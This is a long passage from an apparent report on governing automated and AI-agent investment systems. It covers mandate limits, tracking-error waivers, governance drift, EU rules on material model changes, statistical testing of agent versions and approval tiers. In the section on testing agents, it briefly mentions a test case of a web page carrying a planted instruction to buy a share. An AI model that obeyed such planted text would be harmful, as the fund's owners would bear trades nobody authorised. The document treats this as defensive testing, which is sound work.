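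An institution with its own account can change the mandate under its contract with the manager. The Illinois State Board of Investment invests pension money for state employees. Its standard contract, the *Investment Management Agreement* (2022), gives the manager sole discretion to invest within the attached guidelines. It also binds the manager to written objectives and guidelines that it receives "from time to time". That clause does not require the manager to agree to new guidelines. By contrast, a sample clause in Law Insider's *Investment objectives and guidelines*, from an online library of contract clauses, requires written consent from both sides.

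Under the Illinois wording, a new guideline could bind the manager before anyone has coded it into the automated system, so the manager should ask for a few days' notice and stop the affected purchases in the meantime. If both sides must sign, the client cannot tighten a limit until the manager agrees. A better clause would let the client tighten a limit alone, with notice, but require the manager's consent to loosen one, since the manager may not be equipped to handle the extra risk.

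### A request to raise the limit from 6% to 7%

Suppose the manager of a $1 billion fund asks the trustees to raise the tracking-error limit from 6% to 7% because the system keeps reaching the current limit. If the system uses the full 7%, a year one standard deviation below the benchmark would mean a shortfall of $70 million instead of $60 million. Assuming annual differences from the benchmark average zero and follow a bell curve, a shortfall at least that large would occur in about one year in six.

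The chance of trailing the benchmark by more than $100 million in a year also rises, from 4.8% to 7.7%, or from about one year in 21 to one in 13. Any such shortfall would be in addition to any fall in the benchmark itself.

The trustees presumably chose 6% based on how far they thought the fund could afford to fall behind. A system that keeps reaching the limit does not change what the fund can afford. The manager therefore needs to explain what the system is doing and also show that the fund's circumstances have changed or that the trustees misjudged them.

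Some systems will reach any limit. One that simply maximises expected return will normally use all the risk it may take, whether the cap is 6% or 10%. Others have a preferred level. Suppose that the system expects to beat its benchmark by r for each unit of tracking error, and its objective subtracts a penalty for risk. It then maximises

r × TE − λ × TE²,

where TE is tracking error and λ sets the size of the penalty. The result is highest at TE = r ÷ 2λ. With r at 0.3 and λ at 2.4, the system prefers 6.25%. The risk function can find this out by running it offline with a limit of 8%. If tracking error settles at 6.25%, the 6% limit is slightly tight and 7% is more than the system needs. If it goes all the way to 8%, the trustees can expect another request soon after they agree to 7%.

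But r is the system's own estimate of its skill. If the system becomes overconfident and raises r to 0.4, its preferred tracking error rises to 8.3%, even though its real skill is the same. It would take decades of returns to detect the mistake.

Other evidence is available sooner. Suppose expected tracking error was 4.8% a year ago and is 6% now. The risk function can recalculate the tracking error of last year's portfolio using today's estimates of volatility and correlation. If the result is close to 6%, markets have become more volatile and the system's positions have not become more aggressive. If it is still about 4.8%, the system has taken bigger or riskier positions. The reviewers should also check that the same estimation method was used for both dates, since a new risk model can lower the risk estimate and make room under a limit, as it did at JPMorgan in 2012.

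They should also compare the estimated tracking error with the realized figure. If true tracking error is 6%, the figure calculated from 60 days of returns should usually fall between about 4.9% and 7.1%. A figure of 8% would suggest the estimate is too low and the fund is already taking more risk than even the new limit would allow. In that case the system should reduce its positions.

These findings support a permanent increase only if they show a stable preference slightly above 6%, the forecasts have held up, and the fund can bear the larger shortfall. Overconfidence or bigger positions are reasons to correct the system, and a spell of volatile markets justifies temporary relief at most.

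### Breaches caused by the market, and waivers

Suppose the portfolio has a tracking error of 5.5% and market volatility rises by a fifth. Tracking error rises to 6.6% even if the system makes no trades. To bring it down to 6%, the system would have to shrink every difference from the benchmark by about 9%. If its overweight positions add up to $400 million, it must sell about $36 million of them and buy the same amount of its underweight ones. At crisis trading costs of 2%, the sales and purchases together cost nearly $1.5 million, which is largely wasted if markets calm down a fortnight later.

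The mandate can avoid this with a grace period like the one in the 5% clause, during which the pre-trade control blocks only trades that increase tracking error. Volatility may keep rising, however, so the mandate should also set a second limit, perhaps 8%, at which the manager must start reducing positions immediately.

Unlike a grace period, which applies automatically because the board agreed to it in advance, a waiver is a decision about one case and should come from whoever set the limit. It should include the reason, the temporary limit, the holdings it covers and its end date, which the code should enforce automatically. An abrupt return from a temporary limit of 7% to the usual 6% could force the system to sell a lot in one day, so the waiver might allow 7% until the end of March and 6.5% until the end of April.

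### Who may tighten a limit in an emergency

If a broker is about to fail or a data feed turns out to be wrong, the risk function may need to cut a limit within minutes, but many boards meet only a few times a year. One solution is to let the risk function tighten any limit on its own, but still require the original approver to agree before a limit is loosened.

The main argument for this is that the approver has already accepted every portfolio that a tighter limit allows. A board that permits tracking error of up to 6% has also permitted 4%. Risk staff usually don't earn bonuses for extra risk, and a mistaken tightening is often easy to reverse. Similarly, Section 13(a) in US law requires a vote when a fund changes from diversified to non-diversified, but not when it changes the other way.

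The argument is incomplete because reaching the safer portfolio costs money. Cutting the limit from 6% to 4% forces a system at 6% to shrink its differences from the benchmark by a third, possibly in the worst week of the year to trade. Tightening a limit can also add risk. If a fund has sold stock-index futures to protect $100 million of shares, a ban on futures removes the protection. The risk function is also biased towards caution, because people will blame it for a large loss but seldom for a missed gain. Several cautious cuts could turn an active fund into an expensive index fund. Finally, investors may not want less risk. Under Section 13(a), a fund that promised to concentrate in technology shares cannot drop that policy without a shareholder vote, even if spreading its money would be safer.

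On balance, the risk function should be able to tighten limits on its own, but only limits that the board has listed in advance. The list should exclude any limit that could remove a hedge if tightened. A cut should stop the system from adding risk but should not force it to sell unless the chief investment officer agrees. The risk function should tell the approver the same day, and the cut should lapse after perhaps ten business days unless the approver confirms it, because a cut with no end date would in effect let the risk function rewrite the mandate. A lapse in the middle of a crisis would be dangerous, so the approver needs a way to meet at short notice.

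### Governance drift

Limits can also loosen without anyone deciding that the fund should take more risk. This is part of the governance drift that CFA Institute's post warns about.

Small increases are easy to approve because people compare each new limit with the previous one. If a tracking-error limit rises from 6% to 6.5%, then to 7%, 7.5% and 8%, no step is more than about 8% of the previous limit. Together, the steps raise the limit by a third and add $20 million to a $1 billion fund's shortfall in a one-standard-deviation year. Nobody is likely to ask for a reduction between increases, since a limit that the system doesn't reach causes no trouble.

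If a board raises the tracking error limit in a volatile year and leaves it there, the fund can build dangerously large positions when markets calm. Suppose volatility doubles, and positions that used to produce a tracking error of 3.5% now produce 7%. The board raises the limit from 6% to 7% to avoid forced sales. When volatility falls back, the same positions produce 3.5% again, and the system can double them without breaching the limit. If it does, and volatility doubles again, tracking error reaches 14%.

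The post warns that a firm may also extend a system beyond its original mandate because it "seems to work". For example, a system that the board approved for rebalancing index funds might take over the fund's cash, and later its corporate bonds, which are much harder to sell. Each new use should require the same approval as a new limit, even if the code stays the same.

The clearest signs are in the records. A waiver that the board has renewed four times is no longer temporary, and a list of limits that have only gone up suggests that nobody reviews them in calm markets. The post also mentions dashboards that take the place of serious questioning, and people who presume that the system's output is correct. These signs do not prove there is a problem. A limit may need repeated waivers because the board set it too low, in which case it is better to raise the limit openly, with the full analysis,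 than to renew the waiver again.

It is hard to know how common this is, because the post does not count cases and its textbook example, Two Sigma, concerned models rather than limits.

The simplest remedy is to end every increase that responds to market conditions on a fixed date, after which the old limit returns unless the original approver renews the increase. Section 15(a) of the US Investment Company Act sets a similar rule for advisers' contracts, which can last beyond two years only if the directors or shareholders approve their continuation at least annually.

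Renewal can also become a formality, so each request should show the original limit beside the current one, with the difference in money. Trustees who see "$80 million, originally $60 million" are more likely to question the increase than those who see "8%, currently 7.5%". After two renewals, the manager should have to propose a permanent amendment or let the increase lapse. CFA Institute's post also recommends regular "agent challenge" sessions, in which the committees examine scenarios and ways the system could fail. A useful exercise would be to run the current system under its original limits. If the portfolio hardly changes, the board can restore those limits with little disruption.

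## Deciding which model changes are material

A system's behavior can change even if its mandate stays the same. Engineers retrain its models, reword its prompts, fix its bugs and switch its data suppliers, sometimes several times a week. This work would stop if every change needed full testing and approval, so a firm has to decide which changes do.

### ESMA's definition

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA defines a material change as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, trading system or strategy. Firms must retest after such a change, and must timestamp, approve and record it. ESMA gives a non-exhaustive list of six types of change after which it considers retesting good practice. The table gives an investment example of each.

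| Type of change | Investment example |
|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | A system that ranked companies by price relative to earnings now ranks them by price relative to cash flow |
| Execution behaviour | The software completes a purchase in an hour instead of a day |
| Scope | A system approved for American shares starts trading Japanese ones |
| Risk controls | The automatic stop rises from $20 million of orders to $30 million |
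| External dependencies | The firm switches to another supplier of prices |
| Adaptive capabilities | Engineers retrain the forecasting model on another month of data |

The word "may" makes the definition much wider than the list, because almost any edit may alter behaviour, including a new version of a mathematical library that rounds numbers differently. The law firm Macfarlanes also calls the definition broad in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. A firm that took the definition literally would retest constantly, so in practice somebody has to decide how much alteration is enough to require a retest.

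The briefing is not binding, and regulators that depart from it do not have to explain why. The duty to test before a substantial update comes from RTS 6, which is law. ESMA's definition is guidance on how to read the regulation.

The briefing's passages on AI also give no numerical threshold for a material change and no method for comparing two versions of a system whose output can vary even when the system has not changed. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive behind it, specifically addresses AI. It warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It expects firms to cover AI in the annual self-assessment required by RTS 6 and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently treat algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually.

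### Numerical thresholds in banking and insurance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sets numerical thresholds for deciding which changes to banks' credit models are material. Many EU banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans, and a model that rates the loans as safer lets the bank hold less. The thresholds apply to risk-weighted exposure, which counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. A change is material, and needs the supervisor's permission, if it reduces risk-weighted exposure by at least 1.5% for the whole group or by at least 15% for the loans the model covers. A reduction of at least 5% for those loans requires two months' notice. The bank can report most smaller changes afterwards, at least once a year.

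For example, a bank might have €100 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which €8 billion comes from loans that its mortgage model rates. If a new version of the model cuts the €8 billion to €7 billion, the reduction is 1% of the bank's total and 12.5% of the model's, so the bank only has to give notice. A cut to €6.7 billion would be a reduction of about 16% in the model's total and would need permission.

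Only decreases count in this test, because the supervisor's main concern is too little capital. An investment firm should count changes in both directions, since a model that suddenly takes too little risk can also be bad for the client.

EU insurers may also use internal models to calculate their capital. Under Article 115 of the Solvency II Directive, each insurer writes a policy that specifies which model changes are major and which are minor, and the supervisor approves the policy together with the model. Major changes then need the supervisor's prior approval, as does any change to the policy. The article sets no percentage threshold, so one insurer might classify a change as major if it moves the capital requirement by 5%, and another might use 10%. This approach would suit a manager and a pension fund, which could agree on such a policy when they sign the mandate.

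A numerical threshold gives certainty, because an engineer and a validator who do the same sum get the same answer, and the engineer can often estimate it before starting work. But relying on thresholds alone would leave out many material changes, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) found when it reviewed the credit thresholds. Banks had complained that some approvals took several years, and the EBA agreed that the volume of applications was delaying repairs to faulty models. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) proposes to keep all three percentage thresholds and shorten a separate list of changes that are material whatever their size. The EBA considered using only the percentages, but estimated that about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years would then not have counted as material, which means that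 most had needed approval because of their type and not their measured effect. That share may be lower in future, because those years included an unusual amount of repair work on banks' models.

The EBA kept a list of material changes because the effects of some fundamental changes appear only at another stage of the business cycle. Under its draft, a bank that replaces a simple linear model with a neural network needs permission even if its capital requirement does not change. The same reasoning applies to investment, where two models may hold nearly identical portfolios in a calm month and very different ones in a crash. A firm should therefore treat a change as material if its measured effect exceeds a threshold or if it is on a short list of changes, such as a new kind of model, asset class or permitted action.

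### Splitting a change to stay under the line

Anyone who knows a threshold can also avoid it by splitting a large change into steps small enough to stay below it. Suppose the bank cuts its mortgage model's total by 4.5% four times. Each cut is below 5%, so the bank could report all four afterwards, but together they reduce the total by 16.8% (1 − 0.955⁴), which is above the 15% threshold.

The regulation forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. The EBA's draft would require banks to assess modifications together if they happen at the same time or are of the same nature. For example, if a bank changed its method for valuing houses as collateral in spring and its method for offices in autumn, the two would count as one change. As an exception, a bank may split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it does so under a phased plan and notifies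 the supervisor.

Somebody still has to decide whether two modifications are "of the same nature", and a firm that wants to split a change will describe the parts differently. Firms can also make a change look smaller by dividing up the system. ESMA warns that, without a common idea of what counts as one trading strategy, a firm may claim to run thousands. A change that moves 12% of a fund could then appear as forty tiny changes, each to a different strategy. The total is harder to hide if the firm always measures the effect on the whole portfolio.

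### Comparing two versions

The firm can measure that effect by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the proposed portfolios. Market movements don't distort the comparison because both versions use the same market data.

The first comparison is between the weights. The distance between two portfolios is

d = ½ Σ |new weight − old weight|.

If the old version holds 50% shares, 30% bonds and 20% cash, and the new one holds 46%, 32% and 22%, the differences are 4, 2 and 2 points. The distance is half their sum, 4%, which is the part of the fund that would have to move.

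The firm should compare turnover separately, over a sequence of dates, because a new version may hold similar portfolios on average but trade far more. If turnover rises from 40% to 100% of the fund a year and trading costs 0.2% of the amount traded, the fund loses another 0.12% a year. The firm should also compare tracking error, using the approved risk model for both versions so that any difference comes from the portfolios, and count how often each version comes close to a limit.

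Banks already run a comparison of this kind on their market-risk models. In 2015 the European Commission added a test in which the bank calculates its risk numbers with and without the change for up to 15 consecutive business days. To be material, the change must first move a risk number by at least 1% on the first day. It must also, on at least one day of the test, move either that kind of number by 10% or, roughly speaking, the bank's total market-risk requirement by 5%. Increases and decreases both count. A separate regulation for banks' newer "alternative" market-risk models took effect in November 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ* (2025).

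Using the largest daily difference is a good idea because an average could hide one very different day. But 15 quiet days reveal little about how a model would behave in a crash, so an investment firm should add inputs from periods such as March 2020. Someone other than the person proposing the change should choose those inputs.

Tests on old data are less reliable for language models because their training data includes accounts of what happened next. If the new version contains a more recent language model, its training data may cover a crash that the old one's did not, and the comparison would measure recall as well as judgement. Ang and colleagues disguise their agents' inputs to reduce this problem, but do not claim to have eliminated it. Testing on invented market scenarios is another partial remedy.

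### Measuring the system's own spread

If the model is a fixed formula, any difference between the portfolios from the old and new versions comes from the change. Two runs of the same version of a probabilistic system also differ, so the firm should begin by running the unchanged version many times on the same inputs to measure that variation.

In a hypothetical fund, 200 runs of the approved baseline put an average of 15% in technology shares, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the results follow a bell curve, about 95% lie between 12% and 18%. An engineer then rewords a prompt, runs the new version once and gets 18%, three points more than the baseline's latest run. This is weak evidence that the rewording changed the allocation, because two runs of the unchanged version would differ by at least three points about one time in six.

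The engineer now runs the new version 200 times. It averages 19%, with the same standard deviation. About 150 of its runs are above 18%, compared with about five of the baseline's. The new version is clearly outside the baseline's spread, and the edit has moved about $40 million into technology shares.

A difference can be real without being important. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 200), or 0.15 points, so 200 runs are enough to reliably detect a shift of one point, or $10 million. If a firm treated every detectable shift as material, nearly every change would again need approval.

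The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the baseline's standard deviation were five points, its usual range would be roughly 5% to 25%. Most runs of a version that averaged 19% would fall inside that range, so the firm might dismiss the same $40 million shift as noise. The more erratic the system, the more its builders could change without approval. The firm should use the spread only to judge whether a difference is real, and a fixed threshold to judge whether it is large enough to matter.

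The table shows a full set of results for this prompt edit, with thresholds that the firm might have chosen beforehand.

| Measure | Approved baseline | New version | Material if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between average portfolios | – | 4% | More than 10% | Not material |
| Turnover in a year | 40% | 50% | Up or down by more than half | Not material |
| Average tracking error | 4.0% | 4.2% | Change of more than 0.5 points | Not material |
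| Runs with tracking error above 5.4%, close to the 6% cap | 1 of 200 | 23 of 200 | More than 10 of 200 | Material |

The averages hardly changed, but the standard deviation of tracking error doubled from 0.5 to 1 point, which brought many more runs close to the cap. A reviewer who compared only the averages would not have flagged this edit.

Testing can still miss rare faults, since 200 runs have only an 18% chance of showing a fault that occurs in one run in 1,000. More runs take more time and computing. Ang and colleagues report that runs of their system take minutes. At ten minutes each, 200 runs would take 33 hours one after another, or much less on several machines at once. That is practical for one prompt edit but probably not for twenty a day, which is a reason to release changes in batches and test each batch as a whole.

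### Small changes that add up

Suppose a firm retrains its model every month and counts a change as material if it moves more than 10% of the portfolio. Each retraining moves 2% of the portfolio from bonds to shares. Compared with the previous month's version, none of the year's twelve retrainings is material, but together they move 24% of the portfolio.

Measured against the approved baseline, the cumulative change is 10 percentage points after five retrainings and 12 after the sixth, which exceeds the threshold for a material change. If the firm never made that comparison, the change would reach 24 points by the end of the year. A fund that began with 50% in shares would then hold 74%, without anyone having approved a material change.

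The baseline must therefore stay fixed until a new version passes full approval. If the firm resets it after each minor change, the count returns to zero every month. After the sixth retraining, the firm can seek approval for the new version, which becomes the baseline if approved, or return to an earlier version.

This rule is not very sensitive to ordinary noise. If each monthly retraining moved the model 2% at random in one direction or the other, the typical distance after twelve months would be about 2% × √12, or 7%, but steady drift in one direction would exceed the threshold. That drift may be sensible, since retraining is meant to incorporate new data, but somebody should review where it is heading.

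Approving every retraining separately would be excessive. The EBA's draft lets banks report a recalibration afterwards if it only adds the latest year of data and stays below the thresholds, but requires advance notice if they add older years or remove any. The EBA expects credit models to change rarely because credit risk, unlike market risk, is not supposed to change often. Firms have a better reason to retrain investment models often. A firm could approve the retraining procedure once, then let it run every month as long as the total distance from the baseline stays below 10%.

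The comparison also requires a baseline that still runs. If the provider withdraws a language model that the baseline depends on, the firm can no longer run the baseline on new inputs. The firm should therefore save the baseline's results on a fixed set of inputs at the time of approval, including the repeated runs that measure their spread.

### Five hard cases

The length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. In the design by Ang and colleagues, agents favour forecasting methods based on valuation when prices look stretched. In the March 2026 run, the agent for US growth shares gave those methods 60% of the weight and the historical premium on shares 5%. Deleting one sentence about valuation could reverse that weighting, while rewriting the whole file for clarity might change nothing. Every prompt edit, even a spelling correction, should therefore go through the comparison.

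A vendor can update a language model without the firm changing anything, but ESMA still holds investment firms "fully and solely responsible" for compliance when they use third-party algorithms. Since the firm usually cannot inspect the vendor's changes, it should presume that the update is material until the comparison shows otherwise. It should also test the whole chain of agents together. Under the EBA's draft, a bank whose change affects several credit models assesses each one separately, which would be too lenient here. If one update makes 18 asset-class agents' forecasts for shares slightly more optimistic, each forecast may look normal, but the portfolio could change substantially.

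It helps to distinguish new data values from new data sources. Replacing yesterday's prices with today's is not a model change. Switching to a new supplier of the same prices is a model change, but often a minor one, and the firm can run both feeds side by side for a few weeks to check for differences such as late prices or a different treatment of dividends. Adding a new kind of data, such as customer reviews, gives the system something new to react to, so it belongs on the list of changes that are always material. The EBA similarly does not count routine updates to the loans a model rates as model changes, but it requires permission when a bank switches a model between internal, external and pooled data.

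A bug fix restores what the firm approved only if the bug appeared after approval, although engineers often argue that any fix does so and therefore needs no approval. When the bug came later, the fixed version should match the baseline, and the firm can confirm this by comparing the two. If the bug was already there at approval, all the tests and limits reflect the faulty behaviour. For example, if a misplaced factor has halved every position since the first day, correcting it would double the fund's tracking error, even though the new code is right. The EBA refused to exempt corrections, including those a supervisor has demanded. If a fault is too dangerous to leave running while people test the fix, the firm can stop the system.

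A change to the risk model is the hardest case because comparing portfolio weights may show no difference. A system well below its tracking-error cap may propose the same portfolio under either model. The firm instead has to hold a set of portfolios fixed and measure their tracking error with both models. If the new model's figures are 10% lower, a 6% cap now allows about 6.7% as measured by the old model.

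### When a model change is a mandate change

That change to the risk model is in effect a change to the mandate, because it alters which portfolios the system may hold. Any change of this kind needs the consent of whoever set the limit, even if the edit to the code is small. The manager can approve an ordinary model change, which affects only which of the permitted portfolios the system chooses.

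A firm can test whether a change alters what its controls allow by keeping a set of sample orders and portfolios close to every limit and running them through the old and new controls. If an order that used to fail now passes, or the reverse, the change has altered what is allowed. The test would catch the effects of a new risk model and of less obvious edits. For example, a data supplier might reclassify a leveraged fund as an ordinary "US large cap" fund, which would add it to the permitted list without a board decision.

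Changes to the objective need separate treatment. In the two-asset fund described earlier, reducing the penalty for risk from 1.5 to 1 doesn't change which portfolios are permitted, so every sample order would get the same result as before. The reduction is still a mandate change if the mandate specifies the penalty, as it should.

Some changes stay within the mandate but would surprise the asset owner. The March 2026 portfolio had a tracking error of 2.41% under a 6% cap. A new version with a tracking error of 5.5% would comply with the mandate, but on a $1 billion fund it would raise a one-standard-deviation annual shortfall from $24 million to $55 million. The trustees accepted that risk when they set the cap, so they have no veto. The manager should still tell them before the release, since they may now regard 2.4% as normal and may want to lower the cap.

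### Who should classify a change

The person proposing a change knows most about it but has a strong reason to call it minor, because a material change means weeks of waiting and possibly a refusal. They may call it minor in good faith, since someone who has spent a month on an improvement will usually believe it is safe.

Under the current EU regulation for banks, a bank that asks for permission to change a model must submit the report of its independent review, but a bank that classifies the change as notifiable does not have to. The supervisor therefore receives less evidence in the cases where the bank may have classified the change wrongly. Under the EBA's draft, someone independent within the bank would have to review the classification of every change, including minor ones. Both the current regulation and the draft require banks to choose the higher category when in doubt.

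Independent reviewers, such as the risk function, are biased towards caution, so they will tend to classify too many changes as material. The queues at banking supervisors show that this is unsafe as well as inconvenient, because a repair to a faulty model has to wait behind all the other changes.

One reasonable division is for the proposer to suggest a category while software runs the comparison on every change, using inputs and thresholds the proposer cannot edit. A change that exceeds a threshold or appears on the list is automatically material. The independent validation team decides doubtful cases and any change to the tests themselves. The EBA requires a bank to give notice before it removes a validation test or lowers its pass mark, but allows the bank to report a stricter test afterwards.

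The validators should also recheck a random sample of the changes classified as minor. If a firm makes 100 such changes a year and five are actually material, a sample of 20 has about a 68% chance of including at least one of them. If the sample includes one, the firm should find out whether the comparison missed something or somebody described the change misleadingly, and recheck the other 80.

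## Approving a material change

The reworded prompt in the hypothetical $1 billion fund was a material change because it brought 23 of 200 runs close to the tracking-error cap, up from one. It may still be a good change. Before the firm releases it, people who did not write it have to test it, somebody has to take responsibility for the decision, and the engineers need a way to undo it.

### From request to release

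The table lists the steps, the evidence that each one produces, and what should stop the change.

| Step | Evidence | What should stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | The exact edit, its purpose and its predicted effect in numbers | No prediction, or an effect on the mandate without the asset owner's consent |
| Independent validation | Test results that a third person could reproduce | A breach of a hard limit, or a result that the proposer cannot explain |
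| Challenge | Written objections and replies | A serious objection without a good reply |
| Decision | A signed approval of one exact version, with any conditions | An approver who gains from the release |
| Limited release | Results from trading a small part of the fund | Any stop condition that the firm wrote down beforehand |
| Full release | Proof that the live version is the approved one | A mismatch, or new behaviour as the sums grow |
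| Record and reversal plan | Who changed what, who approved it and how to undo it | A reversal that nobody has rehearsed |

The engineer should predict the effect before she sees any test results. Suppose she expected the new wording to raise technology shares from 15% of the fund to 16% and leave tracking error unchanged, but the tests gave 19%, and tracking error varied twice as much between runs. She evidently did not understand what the new wording would do, even though the new portfolios might be better. If software proposed the edit, as the meta agent does in the design by Ang and colleagues, a person should still sign the request and take responsibility for it.

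The validators should take the new version from the firm's code store, because the copy on the engineer's computer may differ from the one she submitted. RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires firms to do most of this testing in an environment separate from the one used for live trading. They may use a vendor's or an exchange's test environment, but they remain fully responsible for the testing. In this example, the validators read the 23 runs near the cap and find that the agent counted five analysts' upgrades of the same chipmaker as five separate pieces of good news. The engineer adds an instruction to count them once, and the number of runs near the cap falls to 3. Since this is a new version, the validators have to repeat all their tests.

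Validators establish whether a change does what the request claims, while other people challenge whether the firm should want it. A trader might point out that the new version selects more small companies, whose shares are expensive to sell quickly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, says that challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A junior analyst who spots a flaw may be ignored for lack of that standing.

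Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. The approval should identify one exact version by its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the files, so that any later edit automatically voids the approval. If the approver attaches a condition, such as "automate the data feed by June", the software should stop if that condition has not been met by the deadline.

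For the limited release, the new version might manage $10 million for four weeks while the old one runs the rest of the fund. This tests what a simulation handles badly, such as real trading costs and connections to brokers, but it can easily miss rare faults. If the system runs once each trading day, it runs 20 times in four weeks, and a fault that appears in one run in 200 has only a 10% chance of showing up. The firm can also run the new version 50 times a day without trading on the results. After 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing the fault at least once is over 99%.

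Full release should come in stages too, because replacing 4% of the portfolio in one day means selling $40 million of assets and buying another $40 million. RTS 6 requires the firm to tell its compliance and risk functions, and the traders in charge of the algorithm, about any change in what its systems do. For each material change, the firm must record when it happened, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of.

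The reversal plan has to be ready before the first trade. Restoring the old code takes minutes, but the fund will still hold the new portfolio, and trading back would cost $160,000 at trading costs of 0.2%. Restoring the code can also go wrong. When Knight Capital's software failed in August 2012, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. According to the SEC's order, this made the problem worse because an old, faulty function on those servers also began sending orders.

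### Approval tiers

A firm that put every edit through all seven steps would rarely improve its system. The table lists who approves each type of change, and a change that fits several rows needs the approval listed in the lowest of those rows.

| Change | Who approves | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a spelling correction in a prompt that exceeds no threshold | A second engineer | The automatic comparison with the approved baseline |
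| Material but familiar, such as a rewording that moves 12% of the portfolio | A named executive | Independent validation and a limited release |
| Material and new, such as a neural network in place of a linear formula | The same executive, after the investment committee has discussed it | The same, with more crisis tests and a longer limited release |
| A new kind of action, such as sending orders without human approval | The manager's board, if the client permits the action | The same, plus proof that staff can monitor and stop it |
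| One that touches the mandate, such as a new way of estimating tracking error | The asset owner's governing board, after the manager's own approval | The same, plus the effect on each limit in money |

For a mutual fund, a change to a fundamental policy also needs the shareholder vote described earlier.

The tiers also have to reflect what the system can do. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that sorts systems by the harm they could cause. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026). The framework's four illustrative tiers run from low-risk tools under full human control to high-impact critical systems with some or full autonomy, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory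 Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. So the same rewording could be minor in an agent that summarises company reports but material in one that sends orders.

### A committee or one executive

A committee of three may notice a flaw that one person would miss. If each member has a 60% chance of spotting it, and they look independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. In practice they usually read the same validation report and listen to the same expert, so the chance may be much closer to 60%. Giving each member a veto also blocks more sound changes. If each member independently objects to one sound change in ten, the committee will block 27% of them.

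An executive who approves changes alone can decide the same day and is clearly responsible for the decision. But one person is easier to pressure than a group, especially by someone who sets the executive's bonus. RTS 6 reflects both concerns, calling for a designated person in its article on authorisation and for less dependence on any single person or unit in its opening text.

For most material changes, a named executive should decide after hearing the committee, but should not be able to overrule the validators single-handedly. If the validators reject a change the executive still wants, the manager's board can decide. This keeps one person responsible for the approval without letting that person ignore bad test results.

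A firm with six employees cannot have a separate validation department. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for this, since it bases the quality of validation on the rigour of the review, not on how the firm is organised. The live monitoring rules in RTS 6 offer a useful definition of independence. The risk control function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. The firm may hire an outsider for that role.

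A small firm could apply the same idea to model changes. The reviewer should not have written the change, should earn nothing extra from its release, and should report the results to someone other than the builder. Two engineers who review each other's work meet only the first condition, and each has a reason to be lenient. If the founder built the model, runs the firm and owns most of it, nobody inside can be independent, so the firm needs an outside validator on a fixed fee. Clients should be able to ask for the validator's report. The firm can also choose a simpler system that an outsider can test in a week.

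### Testing an agent before approval

An agent needs repeated runs, a fixed set of test cases, and tests on events that its language model cannot already know about.

The test cases should include ordinary days and days when something goes wrong, such as a missing price, two contradictory news reports, or a web page with a planted instruction to buy a particular share. Each case needs a written definition of failure, which is easier to write if the agent's purpose is stated precisely. According to *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests stating an agent's boundaries in terms that people can test. A bank may also treat activity outside those boundaries as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Under that approach, an agent that made a profitable trade through an unapproved broker would fail.

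Engineers can adjust a prompt until it passes the test cases they know without fixing the fault. The validators should keep some test cases secret and replace any that the engineers have seen.

Suppose the firm accepts a new version only if it breaches no hard limit in 300 independent runs, and the new version passes. The firm can then be 95% confident only that the true breach rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), by the same calculation used earlier for 1,000 clean runs. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

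Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what happens after a breach. If the agent proposes one portfolio a day and ordinary code blocks any that exceed a limit, a 1% rate means two or three blocked proposals a year, which is only a nuisance. But if an agent makes 50 web searches a day and 1% of them reveal the fund's plans, it leaks those plans every other day on average, and pre-trade controls on orders would not detect the leaks.

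The result also depends on the 300 runs being independent. If the validators run 30 market situations ten times each, and the agent either handles a situation properly every time or fails it every time, they have only 30 independent observations. With no failures in 30 situations, the true share of bad situations could still be as high as 9.5%. Validators usually learn more from adding situations than from repeating the same ones.

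Retesting can also mislead. A version with a true breach rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-run test by luck. If the engineer can make a trivial edit and try again, for up to five attempts in total, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%, so the record should include every failed attempt. A single breach should also lead to an investigation, not just a larger sample, since the engineer may be able to fix the cause.

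Backtests, in which a system trades on historical data, are unreliable for systems built on a language model because the model's training data may include what happened next, and an agent that can search the web can look it up. Forward testing avoids this by using only data from after the model's training ended, normally with pretend money. If training ended in June and the test takes place in December, the firm has at most six months of usable history. If the firm switches to a newer model, the usable history starts again from the end of that model's training.

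A three-month forward test is long enough to check whether the agent obeys the rules, what its trades cost, and how much its runs differ. It is far too short to measure investment skill, which can take decades of returns to establish, so the approver should treat any claim about higher returns as a hypothesis.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

The best-documented case of a bad model approval did not involve AI. In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely investors think companies are to repay their debts. Two 2013 reports describe what followed, one by the bank's own task force and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

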